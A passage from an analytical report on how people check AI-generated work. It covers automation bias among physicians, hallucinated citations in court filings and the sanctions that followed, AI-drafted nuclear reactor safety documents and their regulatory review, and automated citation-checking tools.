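When the suggested rating for a mammogram was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right one, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were ratings without any written argument, so the figures don't apply directly to document review.

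The effect of training is harder to judge. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had just completed 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

How a model presents its reasoning may also matter. HealthManagement reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases with a model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. But *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from systematically biased advice.

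The best evidence on warnings comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not see the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

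That is about half of the 14-point loss that Qazi and colleagues measured, although the two trials used different models and different physicians. The warning pointed to particular recommendations, so it may work much better than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. The warning also depends on the three other models detecting the error. If they all make the same mistake as the first model, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

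## Court filings: review by opponents and judges

Courts have the best public record of false citations that got past the person who signed the filing. Most filings are open to the public, unlike patient messages or asylum files. Opposing lawyers have a motive to check them, because a fake citation discredits the argument that rests on it. A judge who finds one often publishes an order explaining who wrote the filing, who signed it and what they failed to check. But the record covers only the errors that somebody noticed.

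### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 after finding little data on the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. The United States has the best coverage because its court records are easier to obtain.

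*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by generative AI, and discussed the AI use in more than a passing reference. An opponent's allegation isn't enough by itself, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The list excludes fake citations with other causes and includes cases that ended with only a warning. Other trackers use different rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

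Demir reports that the database held 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Many of these matters may also involve invented cases, because one entry can list several kinds of error. The true share of unsupported claims could well be higher, because a misreported ruling is less likely than an invented case to qualify a matter for the database. An invented case is strong evidence that someone used a language model, but a misreported ruling might just be careless or aggressive advocacy, so a judge has less reason to mention AI.

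### Lawyers, unrepresented litigants and judges

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted the American cases by who had relied on the false material.

| Who relied on it | US cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, including experts, judges and prosecutors | about 20 | 1% |

Lawyers' share of the cases has hardly changed as the database has grown. In March 2026, eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) counted 412 American cases involving people without lawyers and 257 involving lawyers. Lawyers therefore accounted for 38% of the cases in these two groups, compared with 40% in October.

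Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers and unrepresented litigants each produce, so it is unclear whether unrepresented litigants are more careless. Their errors may also be easier to catch, because their opponent is often a lawyer with access to a commercial legal database.

Few judges are involved, but a judge's error goes straight into a decision. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Chuck Grassley, who chaired the US Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. A judge's order, unlike a brief, has no opponent, so an error may stay in the ruling unless a losing party looks up the authorities and objects.

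### Why the count is not an error rate

To get an error rate, we would have to divide the number of cases with invented material by the number of cases in which someone used AI to draft a filing. The database supplies neither number. Let *F* be the true number of cases with invented material, *d* the share in which someone detects it, and *r* the share of detected cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds and includes. Then

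recorded cases = *F* × *d* × *r*

Demir's figure for 2026 was 1,264. The actual number of such cases would be about 2,500 if half of them end up in the database, or about 25,000 if one in twenty does. We can't tell from the database which is closer, and a lawyer who quietly withdraws a brief after a call from the other side may never appear in it.

The number of AI-assisted filings is also hard to measure. Researchers at Stanford used Charlotin's cases to calibrate software that detects machine-written text, then applied it to complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on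 its settings. Complaints mainly set out facts, so we couldn't use even a reliable figure for them to work out how many briefs full of case citations were written by a model.

It is also unclear whether the number of affected filings is rising or falling. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues wrote that it was growing steadily. Robert's later figures show a decline from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but some of the decline probably reflects delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were apparently older decisions. Judges may also be writing less about these incidents as they become routine.

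Charlotin himself thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, because "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable reading of the recorded cases, given how many lawsuits courts handle, but it also assumes that few cases go unrecorded, and the database can't be used to check that.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case began with a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers had trouble finding federal cases through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help oppose a motion to dismiss. Their filing cited at least six rulings that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and the fake rulings contained their own quotations and citations.

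According to Charlotin's entry, the airline's lawyers and the court both challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A copy is normally good evidence that a case exists, but only if it comes from a source independent of the one that supplied the citation.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel based his finding of bad faith on how the lawyers behaved after the challenge, including their false statements to the court. The opponent and the judge had done the checking that the lawyer who signed the filing should have done.

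### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Large firms with careful procedures have made the same mistake. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities.

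Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm on the other side, found errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Above the Law (2026) reports that the partner responsible, Andrew Dietderich, learned of them on a Thursday, a week after the filing. He wrote to the judge that Saturday with a list of the errors. He added that the firm had already rechecked all its filings in the case and had found no other errors it believed to be AI-related.

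Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, quotes the letter as saying that the firm "maintains comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI but that they "were not followed" here. By this account, the failure occurred inside the firm, but an outside reader exposed it. The motion also asked for *ex parte* relief, an order a court can make before hearing from the other side. If a judge grants such a request at once, opponents have no chance to check the citations first.

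### False citations on both sides in Mississippi

Review by an opponent can also fail completely. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over unpaid legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a local lawyer who sponsored that person's appearance in court. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a sanctions order that the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued on 8 June 2026, describes what each of the four lawyers did.

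Kathryn Williams, representing the city, used AI research software to prepare two filings that cited four nonexistent cases. Williams first told the court that the software covered the states where Williams's firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, but later said it should have covered the region. The firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, but Williams, a partner, did not. Kathleen Wilson, representing Withers, used a program called First Drafts to draft a response, which cited two more nonexistent cases.

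Neither local lawyer checked the citations, although their signatures appeared on the filings. Shauncey Ridgeway had discussed the substance of Wilson's drafts but hadn't looked up the cases. Mark McClinton didn't know that the city's two filings were being submitted. He had let Williams add his signature to earlier documents without reading them himself.

Neither side appears to have caught the other's fake cases either. Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered them when it couldn't find the cited authorities. All four lawyers learned of the fake cases in their own filings from the court's order of 10 December 2025, five weeks after the city filed its main motion. Opposing lawyers have a motive to check each other's citations, but that evidently isn't enough when they aren't checking their own.

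Williams also argued that the legal propositions in the city's filings were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave no credit for this, quoting another court that had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

### Fake cases in a judge's order

In a California dispute over custody of a dog, neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial judge noticed two fake cases. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited them in a letter refusing shared custody. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that Torres Campos's lawyer answered the letter without noticing the fake cases, then cited both in a proposed order. The trial court adopted that order, which went against Torres Campos.

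The fake cases came to light only after that ruling. According to the law firm AALRR, Torres Campos first raised them in a second attempt to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because the opening brief was late. The appeals court agreed that the trial court should not have relied on invented law, but let the order stand because Torres Campos's own lawyer had submitted it without checking. It also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*. Each new document made the citations look better established, although nobody had looked up the cases.

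### Who pays for the checking

A lawyer who files an unchecked brief saves some time, but Liu and colleagues note that opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges then have to check it, and cite several rulings in which courts complain that they are badly placed to do so. An invented case can take longer to check than a real one, because failing to find it in one database doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

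After an error is found, the court and the clients still have to deal with its effects. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), which Barago discusses, a federal appeals court described the work of tracing false citations and questioning the lawyers as "a case within a case". In the Mississippi dispute, the court held a hearing, cancelled the trial and could not decide the city's main motion. It also removed all four lawyers, so both clients had to find new ones or, in Withers's case, continue without a lawyer.

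Opponents can sometimes recover the cost of dealing with errors in a filing. An Oregon appeals court made one side's lawyers pay just over $8,000 for the work their errors had caused. But the opponent usually has to find the errors promptly and keep a record of the hours spent. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 but ordered the money paid to the court, because the opposing lawyers had apparently noticed nothing until the judges raised the matter. Fee awards are also unlikely to help much when the filer has no money.

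Judges increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. A Minnesota court quoted in the ABA Journal said that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers must at least do a basic check of each other's citations. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, replies in effect that lawyers already have to read the cases they are answering. Dawson's reply is persuasive for cases central to the opponent's argument, but weaker for a long list of minor citations, which a lawyer might reasonably ignore if there were no risk that they were fake.

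### Sanctions and deterrence

Penalties vary widely. The table draws on Vaquill, the Mississippi order and Ward and Smith's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*.

| Case | Court | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Federal appeals court, Fifth Circuit | $2,500 |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | Federal appeals court, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each for two lawyers, and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
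| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Federal court, Mississippi | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500, all four lawyers removed, two barred from the district for two years |
| *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic* | Bankruptcy court, Alabama | Lawyer removed from the case; firm paid over $55,000 of the opponent's fees |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal court, Oregon | $110,204, the largest American total involving a lawyer |

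Large penalties are unusual. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than one dollar and 116 with a professional sanction. The median of those payments was $3,000. If a lawyer expects a 1% chance of having to pay $3,000 for an unchecked brief, the average loss is $30, which is less than most lawyers charge for a few minutes' work. If sanctions deter lawyers, they probably do so mainly by threatening reputations and licences.

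Judges have differed on whether to fine local lawyers who sign filings without reading them. Aycock fined and removed both local lawyers in June. In November a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it.

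In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama federal judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment can't be working, because there are so many cases to cite. The judge therefore disqualified the lawyers, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research*. The recorded numbers seem to support this reasoning. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing, so there might have been even more cases without the fines. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year.

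Wilson's conduct is more direct evidence, though it concerns only one person. Wilson apologised to Aycock at the hearing in January 2026. In March, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, Wilson filed two documents that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. The episode suggests that being caught and questioned isn't always enough to prevent a repeat. Because Aycock had not yet penalised Wilson, we can't tell whether a fine would have been enough.

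Either deterrence or better software could equally well explain the decline in recorded cases during 2026. A stronger test of deterrence would compare courts that adopted tougher penalties or new rules with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change.

### Verification rules in California and Texas

Several states are making the signatory's duty more explicit. California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output, and these cover the courts' own use, which matters after cases like the dog dispute. For lawyers, the State Bar of California has proposed changing the rule on honesty towards courts to require them to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Both measures were still proposals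 in October 2026, according to Demir.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI use but declined to adopt it.

Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry in federal courts, so one objection to new rules is that they repeat an existing duty. The Texas wording would add something useful because it names quotations and holdings, and a signatory who had only confirmed that a case exists could not honestly make that statement. However, both Sullivan & Cromwell and Williams's firm had policies that should have prevented their errors, and a rule that only requires another signature could fail in the same way.

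### Access to the courts

Charlotin's database records only failures, so it leaves out people these tools have helped, such as someone who uses a model to write a sound defence against an eviction. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says it is "no wonder" that people who can't afford a lawyer turn to free or cheap AI, but calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. Liu and colleagues cite a bankruptcy court's view that unrepresented litigants have the most to gain from AI.

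A filing with a false citation can still make a good claim. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Rejecting every filing with a false citation would therefore defeat some good claims.

Easier drafting also hurts other litigants, though. Liu and colleagues quote a Virginia federal court's observation that AI helps unrepresented people produce "voluminous pleadings" and makes those pleadings more likely to contain invented law. Judges who spend time on them have less for everyone else, including other people without lawyers.

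The people with the most to gain are also the least able to check what they file. They usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database, and many don't know that a model can invent a case. A free archive like CourtListener can help them find out whether a case exists, but without legal training it is much harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument. In at least 933 of the matters that Demir reports, a filing cited a real case that did not support its argument.

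## Nuclear safety documents: review by technical specialists

Specialists who work for the developer or the government do most of the checking of reactor safety documents, because opponents rarely challenge these documents as they would a court brief. In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) authorises demonstration reactors under its own process, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors.

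### What a safety analysis is for

A safety analysis has to show that a reactor's design keeps the risk acceptably low. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes how engineers produce one. They list the hazards and work out how the plant would respond to *design-basis accidents*, which it must withstand without harming people or the environment. They also estimate how likely severe accidents are and how much harm each would do, from reactor core damage to illness outside the plant. If the risk is too high, they look for changes to the design or to how the plant will run.

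The document records this reasoning, and many of its numbers are used elsewhere. For example, the limit on how much air may leak from the containment building is used to calculate how much radiation people nearby would receive in an accident. The finished building must also meet this limit when engineers test it.

### How the regulator reviews an application

The NRC traditionally divides an application among technical branches, each of which reviews particular chapters. Reviewers who can't confirm something may inspect the applicant's supporting calculations in an audit, or send a formal *request for additional information*, which the applicant answers on the official record.

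These exchanges can be slow and expensive. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that NuScale Power spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application for its small reactor, and that the review involved 4,000 requests. Reviewers also had to revisit completed work when the design changed, as when NuScale redesigned the valves in the emergency cooling system. But the requests are one of the regulator's best chances to discover that a number is wrong, or that the applicant doesn't fully understand the analysis.

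Reviewers now have tighter deadlines. According to the NRC, an executive order of May 2025 required it to set fixed limits of no more than 12 or 18 months for deciding on licences. *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the wider rewriting of its rules will continue "well into next year".

### The Idaho case study

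A February 2026 study by Sinha Roy and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory seems to be the most detailed public test of a language model on this kind of document. The chapter they generated covers an imaginary gas-cooled reactor inside a real test building, which was converted from the containment of an old experimental reactor. It describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case, so it contains more description than accident calculation.

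The drafting tool was an unfinished Microsoft product built for permit applications. It ran GPT-4o in several roles, with one agent coordinating others that researched, wrote and reviewed the text. The team gave it a prompt for each section, based on an industry template. The tool's function for checking consistency between sections of the finished document wasn't working at the time.

For one section, on the plant's major structures, the team gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and Claude and scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

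| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The two newer models clearly did better, but the comparison covers only one section and doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The Microsoft tool searches a large library for passages, while a chatbot works with whatever fits into one session, so some of the difference may come from how each system handled the documents.

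ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness even though its text never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The omission lowered only its score for technical semantics.

Even the text with perfect scores should have prompted a question. Sinha Roy and colleagues illustrate Claude's technical detail with its description of the protection system, which has "2-out-of-4" voting logic and three independent channels, A, B and C. Two-out-of-four voting normally means the reactor shuts down when any two of four channels detect a problem, but the description lists only three. There may be a good explanation for the mismatch. The design documents may also contain it, in which case checking the text against them would confirm both statements.

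### What a wrong leak limit could do

GPT-4o's draft gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second instead of 5,500, a figure that no source document supported.

Suppose engineers test the finished building and measure a leak of 8,000. That is 2,500 above the limit in the design document but 2,500 below the limit in the draft. If they rely on the draft, they will accept a containment that leaks about 45% more than the design allows.

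If an analyst used the draft's figure to calculate the consequences of an accident, the calculated release of radioactive material would nearly double, assuming the release is roughly proportional to the leak rate. That might push the estimated dose above a legal limit and prompt someone to look for an error that could go unnoticed in a test procedure.

The evaluation team found the error by comparing the draft with the design document. A reviewer might also have found it by comparing chapters, if another chapter had the right figure. The comments that Sinha Roy and colleagues quote from the safety analysts don't mention it. But the tool writes new text each time it runs, so the analysts may have read a version without the error. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often specialists catch mistakes like this one.

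The team also changed the tool's search settings one at a time. When they lowered the minimum relevance of retrieved passages from 80% to 20%, the section gained believable features, such as a secondary control centre, that weren't clearly based on the project's documents. When they raised it to 100%, the section lost real details, including the wind and snow loads. These results are only suggestive, because the team judged them by reading the outputs and mostly had one output per setting. Still, a reviewer wouldn't normally know which settings produced a draft.

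### What the safety analysts noticed

The analysts read the whole chapter and objected to much of it. In one comment, they challenged a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum the building can host. A specialist can reject both that figure and the draft's passages on boric acid control, a method for water-cooled reactors, without checking a source.

The chapter gave no values for some basic physics parameters, including the shutdown margin (how far the reactor is from a chain reaction when it is shut down) and the share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay, which affects how quickly operators can control the power. These values were not yet settled, so a human author would have lacked them too. Sinha Roy and colleagues say the model identified some places where a person needed to step in, but one analyst complained that the chapter did not mark system boundaries clearly.

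Other faults came from the software. The text contained prompt instructions, remarks in the first person and fragments of conversation between the agents, partly because a limit on the number of turns had cut the conversations off. One analyst asked whether a passage was "left over from a prompt". These faults are among the least dangerous because any attentive reader will see them. They also show that nobody has properly checked the text. A newer model will probably leave fewer of them, so readers will lose that warning even if some wrong numbers remain.

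### The estimate of 50% less effort

The analysts estimated that the draft could save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, but nobody timed one team working with the draft and another without it. There was also no good reference document, because the building's approved safety analysis followed an older template with a different structure, and no examples in the new format were public.

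The estimate may still be about right for writing. Experienced analysts know how long a chapter takes, and a complete outline with usable paragraphs is worth something. It is less clear how much checking they had in mind. An engineer who writes a chapter by hand has to look up the leak limit to write it down, so the writing includes some of the checking. With a generated draft, someone has to do that separately. If the draft saves *h* hours of writing and has *n* claims that each take an extra *t* hours to check, then

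net saving = *h* − *n* × *t*

Suppose a document takes 100 hours to write by hand and a language model's draft saves 50. If the draft contains 300 claims and a specialist needs three minutes to check each one, checking takes 15 hours and the net saving is 35. At ten minutes per claim, checking takes 50 hours and the net saving is zero.

People also stated the estimate with more certainty as they repeated it. By the end of their report, Sinha Roy and colleagues call the reduction "demonstrated". A month later, the Department of Energy (2026) said a recent study from the same reactor programme showed that AI could cut both drafting time and "regulatory review cycles" by as much as 50%, while improving accuracy. If it meant this study, the claim about review cycles is unsupported, because no regulator reviewed the chapter.

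### The Everstar demonstration

The same DOE announcement, from March 2026, describes a larger test. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted the preliminary safety analysis for the laboratory's generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day. According to the DOE, a team of people would typically need four to six weeks.

That compares the time to generate a draft with the time people take to finish the task. The one day apparently excludes the expert's review. It also excludes the time experts spent writing detailed instructions for the tool, which Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes. These instructions limited the tool to cited material and explained what each section required and how to check its work. Others could reuse them, but an expert has to review every new document. At ten minutes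 a page, reading 208 pages takes about 35 hours.

One expert evaluated the output. The DOE reported that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth". A DOE spokesperson was more modest, telling Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of a document, which may be a rough draft or may have already passed internal checks. The Idaho study is itself marked Revision 0. The DOE announcement gives no count of errors, so it is hard to tell whether the expert meant a rough draft or a checked document.

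The spokesperson also acknowledged that the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose that operators normally keep a reactor's outlet gas between 700 and 750 °C, and that the safety limit is 850 °C. If a document gives 850 as the top of the operating range, operators could run the reactor up to the limit and lose the 100-degree margin that protects against instrument errors and sudden changes. Because the number 850 is in the source, a reviewer who only checks that it appears there will miss the mistake.

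Gordian also flagged missing information and inconsistencies between its source documents. This could be useful, because people can overlook such discrepancies through several rounds of review. To judge how useful it is, we would need to know how many discrepancies the tool missed and how many of its warnings were wrong.

### Use on real projects

Both tests used an imaginary reactor. The next step for Everstar's tool is a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing participants. Idaho National Laboratory plans to use AI to draft documents, including safety documents, for LOTUS, another of its test facilities.

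Companies already report using these tools on their own projects. TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants* repeats Microsoft's claim that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, cut its permitting workload by 92% and saves an estimated $80 million a year. Southern Nuclear, which operates power plants, uses Microsoft's agents in licensing work. The Aalo figures come from a vendor and describe labour savings. They don't measure how many errors the documents contained. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of what a regulator found when reviewing a reactor application known to be largely written by a model.

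A new rule makes such a review more important. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reports that since October commercial applicants have been able to use analyses and test data from reactors that the DOE or the military has demonstrated. Applicants can therefore avoid repeating good work, but an error in a DOE document could also carry over into a commercial application, where reviewers may be less inclined to question what another agency has already accepted.

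### Whether writing the analysis is part of safety

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf make a more basic objection to these tools. They argue that the purpose of licensing documents is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and control them. British guidance requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". On this view, even an accurate document can fail in its purpose if the operator's engineers didn't do the thinking behind it. Both support nuclear energy. The AI Now Institute, which published their report, quotes Guerra as saying that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through the time people spend on licensing and on learning from failures.

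They also doubt that human review solves the problem. They think checking a draft thoroughly enough to overcome automation bias would probably take longer than writing it. They cite a 2025 review in which NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman examined proposals to have language models write or assess safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman found no studies that compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people supervising it.

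Developers and officials say people remain in charge. In Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025), Microsoft's Nelli Babayan describes the company's tool as "created for human refinement", with a person able to edit every section. The DOE says experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. But in a later comment on DOE presentation slides, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf says the plans include "the elimination of human intervention".

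The developers' reply addresses errors in the text better than it addresses the main objection. Engineers have to ask what is missing from a hazard analysis when they write it, but may never ask when they edit a finished one. In the Everstar test, people had already analysed the hazards and the tool rearranged their work to fit another agency's requirements, so little understanding was probably lost. The risk is greater if a model proposes the hazards or decides which safeguards are sufficient. The DOE's longer-term plans include generating preliminary safety analyses, which would bring the tools closer to that work.

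Some of the evidence that Guerra and Khlaaf use is weaker than their central argument. They point out that GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50% on SimpleQA, but SimpleQA tests what models can answer from memory, while these tools draft from supplied documents. They also warn that the smallest mistake can have catastrophic consequences. Some mistakes could, but nuclear plants have several independent barriers so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. A regulator could test the claim about understanding by questioning an applicant's engineers about their analysis without letting them use a model.

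### How the NRC uses AI

The NRC has adopted AI more cautiously than some developers. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes SimplifAI, an internal chatbot the agency launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers staff questions from NRC documents. The agency's public list of AI uses had only four entries, though Basia Sall, its chief data officer, said each grouped several uses together and that most were still pilots. In March 2026 the NRC was also testing models from OpenAI and Google, but only on public data, so the tests can't show how well the models handle the confidential design information in a real application.

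Another NRC official, Nicholas Buggs, says that specialists stay involved throughout: "We’re always validating, always looking at the outputs" (FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*). FedScoop also lists the NRC as a collaborator in the Everstar test, but the DOE's announcement doesn't.

By June, Sall was crediting AI with shorter reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). Reviews have become faster. The NRC planned 27 months for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant and took 18. But it also took 18 months instead of 21 for Kairos Power's Hermes 1 test reactor, which received its permit in 2023, well before SimplifAI existed. *Efficiency in Motion* (2026), an NRC conference presentation, attributes some improvements to audits and pre-application meetings. At a Senate Environment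 and Public Works Committee hearing (2026), the credit went to efficiencies that Congress had ordered in a 2024 law. AI may have helped, but these accounts don't separate its contribution from the others, and a faster review doesn't necessarily catch as many errors.

### When both sides use models

If applicants and the regulator both use language models, one to draft documents and the other to review them, the next step is to let the two systems communicate directly. Dave and colleagues, at Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories, have built a pilot system that does this. The applicant's agent and the regulator's agent each keep their information private and exchange messages in a fixed format. Anything either side discloses goes into a shared record that neither can alter. Routine questions go through a faster process, others become formal requests, and people make the decisions that matter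 most for safety.

The researchers analysed 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors and reconstructed a typical review, which takes 42 months and costs $89 million. They project that their system would cut this to 15 months and $21 million to $44 million. If each side used its own agents without a common system, the review would take 21 months and cost $54 million to $74 million. The percentage saving depends heavily on the baseline. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation from a month earlier, projected a cost of $28 million. That is 94% less than the $500 million for NuScale, which the slides use for comparison, but only 69% less than the reconstructed $89 million.

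According to Dave's presentation, agents might handle so much of the work because 95% of the interactions in the documents had no issue that blocked progress. The difficulty is recognising the other 5%. If that share applied to NuScale's 4,000 requests, 200 would have been serious. An agent that mistook one in ten of those for routine requests would let 20 through without human review.

The two sides' models may also make the same mistakes. The Idaho tool and the NRC's chatbot both run on OpenAI models, and if a model misreads a table when drafting, a related model may misread it the same way when reviewing. Developers are also likely to add more automated checks before filing. The DOE team, for example, plans an agent that will compare generated documents with NRC guidance. If an applicant's software has already corrected every error that the regulator's software can detect, most of the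 remaining errors will be ones that neither can find.

Requests for information would also become a weaker test of the applicant. An engineer's explanation of why a valve will open in an accident gives the regulator some evidence of whether the company understands its plant, but a correct answer from the company's agent gives much less. The human checkpoints proposed by Dave and colleagues could preserve that evidence, but only if the people doing the checks examine the calculations instead of just approving the agents' summary.

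## Using models to check documents

Agents that review reactor applications are still being piloted, but scientific conferences already use software to look for fabricated references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of such software, describes how the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran an automated checker, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant rate of false alarms. Language models can also check quotations, calculations and arguments. A useful checker has to find most of the errors without raising so many false alarms that people would do better to check everything themselves.

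### How an automated check works

The software first extracts each claim and the source cited for it. It then looks up the source, compares the two and reports whether the source supports the claim. For a legal citation, it has to check the case's name and reference, any quotation and the stated ruling against the source.

A model can attempt these checks in one answer, using only what it learned in training. An agent instead chooses an action, reads the result and then chooses the next action. The agent that Liu and colleagues built can look up a citation in the free archive CourtListener, search the web, open a ruling and search its text. It keeps a list of every citation, quotation and holding, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the list after each action.

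One brief in the test cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number. CourtListener had nothing under that number and Google Scholar had no record of the case, but a web search found a federal court document with the same citation. The agent correctly concluded that the case was real, because free sources often lack unpublished rulings. A checker that stopped after searching CourtListener would have wrongly flagged the case as invented.

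### The LePhantomCite benchmark

LePhantomCite, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, contains 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers planted the five types of error in half of them. The other 300 are statements written by language models about what a case held, and most are wrong. Of the 4,499 citations in the excerpts, 1,107 (about a quarter) are false. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts.

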